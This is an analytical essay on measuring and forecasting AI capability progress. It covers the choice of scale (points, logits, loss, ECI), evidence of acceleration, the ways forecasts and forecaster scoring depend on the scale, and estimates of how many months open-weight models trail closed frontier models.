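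Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, to four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data only, tested how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

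Progress on the fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning may have helped less on these tasks because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

For the measures that did accelerate, several smoothly rising curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the acceleration may have been gradual. A smooth rescaling could remove a gradual acceleration but not a sudden one. Epoch AI's results are good evidence that progress accelerated on the scales it used, but they don't rule out another smooth scale on which progress was steady.

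Lewis offers a more specific explanation, which is that the scales themselves have kinks. METR's suite combines very short, single-action tasks with longer ones that require many actions in a row. The trend in raw scores bends upwards at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out. A small change in the success rate per step can greatly change the success rate on a task with many steps, as in the 30-step example, so the longer tasks should separate models more sharply.

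A sharper test shouldn't by itself change a model's horizon, which is the point where the curve crosses 50%, however steep it is. But METR's standard method fits one steepness per model to short and long tasks together, which can distort the estimate. Lewis shows that if we edit the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon *falls* by about 25%, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% earlier.

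He suspects that the ECI has a similar join, between older benchmarks and newer ones that favour reasoning models. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such join, shows no acceleration, which fits his explanation. He calls the evidence far from conclusive.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, from 2 to 30 minutes, could also have contributed, because a small improvement in that range lengthens the horizon a lot. Leading models crossed it around 2024. METR puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, at 60 minutes. But growth should then have slowed again once models passed 30 minutes, and it didn't. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes on the same suite nine months after Sonnet 3.7, a doubling every 3.7 months.

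A kink in the scale can be tested for, because it should affect every developer at the same level of capability, whatever the date. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looked at each company's best ECI scores separately and found that the acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, when its models were well past the level at which OpenAI's trend had changed. The data are sparse, but this pattern is hard to explain with a single kink in the ECI. It fits better with nostalgebraist's preferred reading, held tentatively, that each company adopted a new training method at a different time.

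### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress that doesn't involve benchmark questions. During *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. *Loss* measures how badly it does this, and is the average of −ln(p) over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

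Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a measure that AI companies could share and use in safety standards. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

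Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. All the losses come from the same test, so the change can't be a result of joining scores from easier and harder tests.

Loss also has equal units for one purpose, compression. A reduction of 0.1 saves the same amount of storage per token whether the loss starts at 1.0 or at 0.8. But that doesn't make loss an interval scale of capability, so it's worth checking whether the acceleration also appears on other scales.

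Perplexity is one alternative. Another is the distance from an irreducible floor. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every token, because people often have several reasonable ways to continue a text or a program, so loss can't fall below some value E. Standard scaling laws say that loss approaches this floor as a power of the computing power used:

loss = E + A/Cᵇ

C is computing power, and A and b are positive constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the distance from the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. The logarithm of that distance then falls by the same amount every year, which makes it a natural scale for progress.

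Nobody knows E for OpenAI's code, so the table gives results for three possible values. The calculations use METR's two slopes and an assumed loss of 0.90 at the break. The table compares the average pace over the 39 months before the break with the pace over the nine months after it.

| Scale | Yearly fall before | Yearly fall after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.022 | 0.156 | 7.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.056 | 0.362 | 6.5 |
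| Log distance from a floor of 0 | 0.024 | 0.186 | 7.9 |
| Log distance from a floor of 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.461 | 9.1 |
| Log distance from a floor of 0.7 | 0.094 | 1.173 | 12.5 |

The acceleration appears on every scale, and it is larger the higher the assumed floor on loss. It would disappear only if a given reduction in loss suddenly became worth a seventh as much at a loss of about 0.90. Scaling laws suggest the opposite, since they imply that each further reduction takes more computing power than the last.

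This result therefore has bigger weaknesses than the choice of scale. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions other problems. OpenAI admits it had little text for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless the record accounts for this, it may hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the earlier slope look too shallow.

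The slow years before the break may also have been unusual. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, applied the accumulated research all at once. Using the slopes in the table, the average fall over all four years is 0.047 a year, only about twice the earlier pace. If gw is right, the rapid improvement should fade as OpenAI uses up the backlog. The data so far can't distinguish this from a lasting acceleration.

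### Progress that loss doesn't show

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3, a later reasoning model, scores 149 with roughly the same loss. No rescaling of loss could reproduce these differences, because any function of loss gives equal values to models with equal losses.

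Loss and the ECI therefore show accelerations at different times. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that includes the ECI's 2024 acceleration. Yet in Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.2 Pro set an ECI record of 155 in December 2025, ten points above the best model of nine months earlier. Someone following only pretraining loss would have missed most of that progress. Loss has since started improving seven times as fast, but that doesn't mean capability is growing seven times as fast.

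In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress doesn't show up in their loss. Among reasoning models with published parameters, ECI at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' ECI (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

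## How does the choice of scale change a forecast?

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 30% in a year, and a forecaster expects the trend to stay steady. The forecast for the following year could be 46%, 50%, 62% or 90%, depending on which quantity the forecaster holds constant.

| Constant from year to year | Next year | Year after | Time from 30% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of failures | 46% | 58% | 7.7 years |
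| Gain in points | 50% | 70% | 3 years |
| Gain in logits | 62% | 86% | 2.3 years |
| Ratio of successes | 90% | 270% | 1 year |

The score passes 100% in the fourth year if it rises by the same number of points each year, but in the second year if the number of successes grows by the same factor each year.

All four curves go exactly through the two known scores. Halfway between those dates they differ by only three or four points, from 17% to 21%, so a record of past scores may hardly distinguish them. If f is the scale on which progress is steady, and a and b are the last two yearly scores, the forecast is

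f⁻¹(2f(b) − f(a))

Choosing a forecast therefore means choosing f, just as choosing a gap formula does.

### Fitting an S-curve

Many forecasters avoid impossible scores by fitting a logistic curve to the scores so far:

score = U × σ(s(t − m))

Here t is the date, U is the ceiling (faulty questions can put it below 100%), m is the midpoint, the date when the score reaches half the ceiling, and s is the slope in logits per year. The forecaster has to estimate U, m and s.

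Scores from well before the midpoint contain little information about them. Near the floor, σ(x) is almost the same as eˣ, so the curve becomes

score ≈ U e^(−sm) × e^(st)

The ceiling and the midpoint now affect the score only through the product U e^(−sm), so a low ceiling with an early midpoint fits as well as a high ceiling with a late one. For example, if the best score on a test is 2% in one year and 4% in the next, a curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 7.8% for the third year and a curve with a ceiling of 50% gives 7.7%. For the ninth year, they give 86% and 47%.

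The slope is uncertain too. If the test has 100 questions, those scores represent two right answers in the first year and four in the second. With a ceiling of 100%, the forecast for three years after the second score is 26%. If luck had changed one answer each year, the forecast would be 88% with counts of one and five, or 3% with counts of three and three.

According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, David Owen pointed out in 2024 that forecasting language models' scores is especially hard before they reach the steep part of the curve. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves to the scores of the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the scores of the larger ones. The curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which scored near zero on a mathematics competition, predicted almost 100% for the largest model, which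 actually scored 12%.

Giving the models hints reduced such errors. Each model attempted the same problems with varying amounts of a worked solution shown, so that even weak models solved some. A single curve described how the score depends on model size and the amount of help, and setting the help to zero gave the forecast. For the Qwen2.5 family, this forecast was 3 points off. Across all families and benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

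The formula assumes that a given amount of help can replace the same increase in the logarithm of model size at every score. Conjoint measurement uses this kind of trade-off to define equal units. The assumption holds roughly in the data, and better for some model families than for others. The method needs worked solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested it on larger models from the same family, which is easier than predicting the score of next year's best model from any company.

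### From computing power to loss to score

Developers often want to know how a model will score before they pay to train it. Pretraining loss follows computing power quite closely, so a common method is to train small models, extrapolate their loss to the size of the large model, and then convert the predicted loss into a score with another fitted curve.

That second curve magnifies any error in the predicted loss where it is steep. Suppose the score rises by one logit each time the loss falls by 0.05. An error of 0.02 in the loss then moves a forecast of 50% by 10 points, but a forecast of 98% by less than one.

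Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared this method with a direct one on twelve benchmarks. They fitted both to smaller training runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The two-step forecasts were off by 4.4 points on average with a straight line from loss to score and 4.7 with a logistic curve. A direct formula was off by 1.5:

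−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the score after a correction for guessing, C is computing power, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. In the opening example, where the score has gone from 10% to 30%, the formula gives 53% and then 72% if computing power grows by the same factor every year. Assuming instead that the logit rises by the same amount each year gives 62% and 86%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to scores at least 5 points above chance, so it doesn't solve the problem of forecasting from scores near chance.

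On some benchmarks, no curve reliably converts loss to score, and rescaling can't help when a model with a better loss gets a worse score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too noisily, or jumped.

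The 39% figure may be somewhat pessimistic. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were all similar, but a trend appeared in a group with a wider range of losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also describes evidence that models with equal loss have equal capability if they learned from the same data. But companies change their data between models and add reinforcement learning after the initial training, so this evidence is little help in forecasting the best models several years ahead.

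### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasters can also use a model's release date, which is public even when its computing power is secret. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and predicted the scores of the best newer ones. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly with a logistic curve. Others extended a straight line in a general measure of capability, either the Chatbot Arena Elo rating or a common factor calculated from several benchmarks, then converted the result into a benchmark score. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

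| Route to the score | From release date | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo ratings | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the common factor | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using the general measure improved the forecast in three of the four comparisons with the direct route. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts over several years would be.

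Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. Around the same time, 421 people answered a survey asking them to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
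| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The trend forecasts in the table are for models with well-tuned prompts and tools. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts score 1, the trend forecast was 0.73, the survey median was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because most of their data predated reasoning models.

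The size of the survey's errors depends on the scale. In points, the error on OSWorld (12.6) is almost twice the error on SWE-bench Verified (7.1). In logits, they are about equal, at 0.57 and 0.55. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the SWE-bench questions are probably faulty. If the maximum achievable score is set at 90% to allow for this, the error on SWE-bench Verified rises to 1.6 logits. It is then larger than the error on Cybench (1.0 logits), which was by far the largest of the four in points.

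### A forecast in capability units

A forecast based on a combined index isn't limited by the maximum score on any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated in late 2025 that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, the best models would reach a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

Few people know what 4.4 units means, so the paper converts it into a time horizon with a formula fitted to METR's results:

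horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The paper puts the 2028 horizon at 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be 168-hour weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of exactly 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. A capability only 0.1 units higher gives nearly 17 of the 168-hour weeks.

This sensitivity comes from the exponential conversion from capability units to hours. The ends of the interval for 2028 are 0.66 capability units apart, a little more than a year of progress at the expected pace. In hours, the upper end is more than 11 times the lower end. Both describe the same uncertainty, but someone planning for AI that can do a month's work unaided may find the forecast much less precise than someone who only wants to know where models will be on the capability scale.

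The forecast has done well so far. The line reaches 3.3 units by October 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models that month. That converts to about 3.3 units, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values are known on both scales. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has changed how it fits the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

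The conversion to hours has also been roughly accurate so far. At 3.3 units the formula gives about 33 hours, and METR's latest estimates put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. But METR's current doubling time is 3.6 months, shorter than the 4.1 months implied by the forecast. If the horizon kept doubling at that rate until October 2028, it would reach about 4,000 hours, twice what the formula gives for 4.4 units.

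One year of accurate forecasting doesn't show that a straight line will keep working. The same method, applied in September 2024 just before reasoning models arrived, would have underestimated the next year's progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* chose that date because it was close to the worst possible one for such a forecast.

A correct forecast of capability also doesn't settle how models will perform at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index.

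### Wrong about progress, or about the curve?

Todd (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts were higher than most. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which was 62 points, or 3.5 logits, above the forecast for the end of 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

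Todd gives two main explanations. The first is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that Todd hadn't fully appreciated that, with steady progress on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is the same size step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

That rule uses the log of the score ratio, which is close to the logit gap when scores are near 0%. It fails at higher scores, where another doubling from 80% would give 160%.

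We can use FrontierMath to check how much the curve could explain. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2024 was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 and 24% afterwards. By the end of 2025, it was 40.7%. The table extends the trend from each starting score by another year.

| Constant quantity | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of failures | 64% | 54% |
| Gain in points | 79% | 57% |
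| Gain in logits | 96% | 60% |
| Ratio of successes | over 100% | 69% |

If the forecast starts from 24%, none of the four formulas comes near 94%, so progress on this test must have sped up in 2026. If it starts from 2%, a constant gain in logits predicts 96%, and the result looks like an ordinary continuation of the trend. The explanation therefore depends partly on whether o3 was a normal step or an exceptional one, and two or three scores aren't enough to tell.

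The curve explains little of the error in Todd's forecast. Todd predicted a rise from 24% to 32% in two years, or 4 points a year, but the actual gain in 2025 alone was almost 17 points. Progress was also about four times faster than predicted when measured in logits, because the two scales nearly agree in this part of the range.

It's harder to say that forecasters misjudged AI progress in general. The best ECI score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so someone who trusted the new trend would have been about right. AI improved faster in mathematics than in other areas. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics index is 170, four points above its general ECI. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind the Millennium Prizes reward was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI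 solution to one such problem in September 2026, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers were forecasting a date and used no benchmark curve, so their error was about progress itself.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions across many subjects, have also risen fast. The best score on the full set was 8% in the paper that introduced the test in January 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The rise is 66 percentage points, or 3.5 logits, in 22 months.

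The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 used tools and the models in the original paper had to answer without them. Part of the rise therefore comes from the tools. If they added ten points, the score without them would be about 64% and the rise 3.0 logits. Most of the improvement would remain, but a forecast curve fitted to the published figures would be too steep.

Even if we take the figures as they are, the forecast for November 2027 is 87% if the failure rate keeps falling by the same ratio, 95% if the score rises steadily in logits, and over 100% if it rises steadily in points. The range is narrower than in the opening example because there is so little room left below 100%. But a model at 95% would make fewer than half as many mistakes as one at 87%.

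### Scoring the forecasters

Reviews of forecasts usually measure errors in percentage points, which favours people who guess close to 0% or 100% when the score ends up near that limit. When FrontierMath reached 94%, a forecast of 99.9% would have been off by only 6 points, a tenth of Todd's error. In logits, its error would have been 4.2, larger than Todd's 3.5, and a forecast of 100% would have had an infinite error. Measuring in points likewise favours pessimists when the result is close to zero, since a forecast of 0.1% for a result of 6% is only 6 points off.

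The scale matters here because one forecaster guessed too high and the other too low. If both guess too low, the one with the higher guess is closer on every scale. So Todd's finding that almost everyone was too low on FrontierMath doesn't depend on the scale, and neither does the ranking of the forecasters who were too low.

The choice of scale can change which forecaster has the lower average error over several benchmarks. Suppose one forecaster predicts 1% on a hard test where the result is 10%, and is exactly right on an easier one. A second forecaster is exactly right on the hard test and predicts 60% on the easier one, where the result is 75%. The first forecaster is better in percentage points, with a total error of 9 against 15, but the second is much better in logits, with a total error of 0.7 against 2.4.

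One way to avoid this problem is to ask forecasters for a range. A result that falls inside the range in points also falls inside it in logits, or on any other scale that keeps scores in the same order. Results fell inside the range for three of Todd's formal forecasts and above it for the other two.

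## Does counting the gap in months avoid the problem?

Counting the gap between two models in months can make the result depend only on the order of the scores. The *time lag* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. If a follower scores 80% today and the leader first scored 80% five months ago, the lag is five months.

Write L(t) for the leader's best score up to date t, and s for the follower's score today. Then

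lag = today − first date on which L(t) ≥ s

For any increasing function f, f(L(t)) ≥ f(s) on exactly the dates when L(t) ≥ s. Two models that tie in percentage points also tie in logits and on every other increasing transformation of the score, so changing the scale changes neither the date nor the lag. This is why, in the earlier example of a constant one-logit lead, the follower stayed one year behind while the lead in points rose and fell.

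The proof covers rescaling a finished score. It doesn't cover rescaling the tests inside an index before averaging them, which can change which models tie, or using different tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) measured how far Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, was behind the American frontier. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI.

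### When no two scores are equal

Those results are ranges because companies release models weeks or months apart, so the leader's past models rarely match the follower's score exactly. Suppose the leader scored 30% twenty months ago, 50% twelve months ago and 90% four months ago, and the follower scores 80% today.

| Definition | Lag |
|---|---|
| Nearest leading model above the follower | 4 months |
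| Nearest leading model below the follower | 12 months |
| Straight line fitted to the leader's scores in points | 5.8 months |
| Straight line fitted to the leader's scores in logits | 7.1 months |

The first two definitions use only the order of the scores, so rescaling can't change them. Together they give lower and upper bounds on the gap, but the bounds are as far apart as two of the leader's releases. A fitted line gives a single number, but that number depends on the scale, because the line assumes that progress was steady in either points or logits.

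On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier. Fitted trend lines gave a gap of 6.1 months, outside that range. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and are less sensitive to the timing of single releases, but concedes that they depend on the choice of curve and can hide a real break in the trend. Kimi K3's score in this comparison, 155.5, was an early estimate. Epoch AI later raised it to 157.3, still between the same two models, so the range didn't change. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier passed 157.3 about 5.1 months before Kimi K3 came out.

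### Looking backwards and forwards

All of these lags are backward-looking. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Estimating it requires a forecast, which in turn requires a scale. The two kinds of lag can differ widely. According to scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

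An analyst can collect many backward-looking lags by setting a series of thresholds on a benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time from when a closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) first passes it to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 passed on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each of those thresholds is 4.3 months.

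The analyst then has to choose a date for the result. Dating it to January, when the clock stopped, makes it a backward-looking lag. Dating it to September, when the clock started, would bias the recent figures downwards, since the only recently started clocks that have already stopped are the short ones.

This method measures how long the gaps lasted before an open-weight model closed them, which can be longer than the new model's own lag. Suppose closed models scored 40% twelve months ago, 50% eight months ago and 60% four months ago, while the best open-weight model stood at 30%. A new open-weight model now scores 57%. It stops clocks that have run for twelve, eight and four months, an average of eight, although the closed model just above it is only four months old. (The choice of thresholds also brings back a little of the scale, because it affects which crossings count.)

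### What a month is worth

Converting between a lag in months and a gap in points requires knowing how fast the leader's score is rising. A gap of 8 index points takes 6.4 months to cover if the frontier gains 15 points a year, and 4 months if it gains 24. At the ECI frontier's recent 14 points a year, it takes 6.9 months, and at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning, it takes 16 months.

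On a single benchmark, each month can correspond to many more points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which AI scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. At that average pace, a seven-month gap equals about 36 percentage points.

Epoch AI's main estimate of how many months open-weight models lag depends on how it treats ties, as well as on how fast the frontier moves. In May 2026, it reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 8 ECI points and four months since January. Those figures imply that the frontier moves 24 points a year, but the trend was 14. Most of the discrepancy comes from the treatment of ties. Epoch AI refitted the index many times on resampled data, and counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed model if it came out ahead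 in at least 5% of the refits. When it required a strictly higher score instead, the lag grew to six months.

Under this rule, open-weight models with few test results tend to have shorter lags than equally good ones with many, because their differences from other models have larger standard errors. If the difference between two models has a standard error of 2 points, a model up to 3.3 points behind counts as level, which takes 2.8 months off the lag at 14 points a year. A standard error of 4 points would take off twice as much. Requiring an open-weight model to win in 95% of the refits would create the opposite bias.

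A lag also doesn't show how much the leader can do that the follower can't. Suppose an open-weight model has just matched the leader's score from six months ago, and the leader then announces a model 10 points better than its last. The gap in points grows by 10 that day, but the lag is still six months, because the new model doesn't change when the leader passed the follower's level. Something like this happened in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about 6 points above Epoch AI's earlier trend line for that date. Conversely, if the leader has barely improved for a year, a follower one point behind can have a lag of twelve months.

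### Ceilings, release dates and unreleased models

A lag in months can't be measured exactly when scores reach the top or bottom of the scale, because changing the scale can't break a tie. If the leader first got full marks eighteen months ago and the follower gets full marks today, the calculated lag is eighteen months. But the follower may be far better than the leader was then, so the true lag could be shorter. If the follower instead scores 0% and the leader rose above 0% ten months ago, the lag is at least ten months and could be much longer.

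A lag in months becomes imprecise well before scores reach the ceiling. Its random error is roughly the error in the score divided by the rate at which the leader's score is rising. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is about one month if the leader is gaining 20 points a year. A score of 96% has a smaller standard error, 0.6 points, but that is more than seven months if the leader is gaining only one point a year. Converting scores to logits doesn't help, because it multiplies the error and the rate by the same factor.

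The choice of date adds another error. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so the measured lag of any model that matched it changes by nearly four months depending on which date the analyst uses. That difference is as long as Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag. Staff can also have a model before either date, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

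Epoch AI points out that the lag between public models may understate the true lag, because the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. scaling01 suspects that such unreleased models explain much of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups have estimated this lag. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated an average for the period since January 2023, again counting statistical ties as catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index and the nearest-above definition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested hacking ability and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version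 of the ECI built from cybersecurity benchmarks. The threshold method has also produced estimates, based on about 110 crossings on 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | 4 months (8 points) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
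| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Threshold method, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Threshold method, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The first two rows are only weak evidence that the gap is widening. The unrounded figure for October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the lag had varied a lot. In mid-2024 the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model. The gaps in points are even harder to compare. In October 2025, Epoch AI described 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which were about 6 points apart on the index at the time. By May 2026, new data and refitting had reduced the gap between those two models to 2.7 points. GPT-5 was still ahead of o3, so a lag based on their order would not have changed.

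yaroslavvb's figure is short partly because it describes the day a model came out. Between releases, the lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day. If open-weight developers produce a new best model every four months, and each one matches the frontier of three months earlier, the lag climbs from three months to seven and then drops back. A study of release days would report three months, and a daily average, like Epoch AI's in May 2026, would give five.

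The largest difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks. Developers of open-weight models may train harder for public tests, or do less to keep the answers out of their training data, and either would make the public gap look too short. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low for much the same reason. But some of the difference could come from errors in the private figures. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, to keep the questions secret from the developers, and a badly configured host lowers the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some FrontierMath problems, which may have helped closed models pass thresholds early. And all three reasoning benchmarks in the collection are private, so the private gap may be longer because open-weight models are further behind in reasoning. I would still give the private figures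 more weight when choosing a model for new work, since a user's own tasks won't be in the training data either.

In cybersecurity, the lag depends on the length of the task. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. On these, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also runs long simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

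Barry's estimate is three months newer and covers a later model, GLM-5.3. Neither estimate shows how long open-weight models will take to match the jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of trend on its cyber index. Months are the right unit for people who defend computer systems, because they need to know how long they have to prepare. But that time is the forward-looking lag, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

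Earlier estimates were longer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 report in which Epoch AI put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task.

### Computing power and price

Another unit is equivalent training compute, which is how many times more computing power the follower's developer would have needed to match the leader using the same methods. An analyst fits a curve from computing power to score, reads off the computing power for each model's score, and divides the leader's figure by the follower's. Rescaling the scores rescales the curve too, so the ratio doesn't change as long as the curve is otherwise the same. In practice, the analyst has to choose the curve's shape, as with a trend line over time.

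The answer also depends on how much ECI scores rise with computing power. If a tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 ECI points, an 8-point gap is equivalent to 6.3 times as much computing power. If it adds 20 points, the same gap is equivalent to only 2.5 times as much.

That exchange rate changes as methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the limit of what open-weight models achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute, then measures how far that limit has moved by checking each curve against models from the next period. Such changes can be large. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 22 ECI points higher than the original GPT-4 and used about a quarter of the computing power.

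For the same reason, the ratio of the computing power two developers actually used is a poor measure of the gap. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, GPT-5 used 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, but GPT-5 scores less than 2 ECI points higher. Kimi K2.5 came out more than five months later, when better methods were available.

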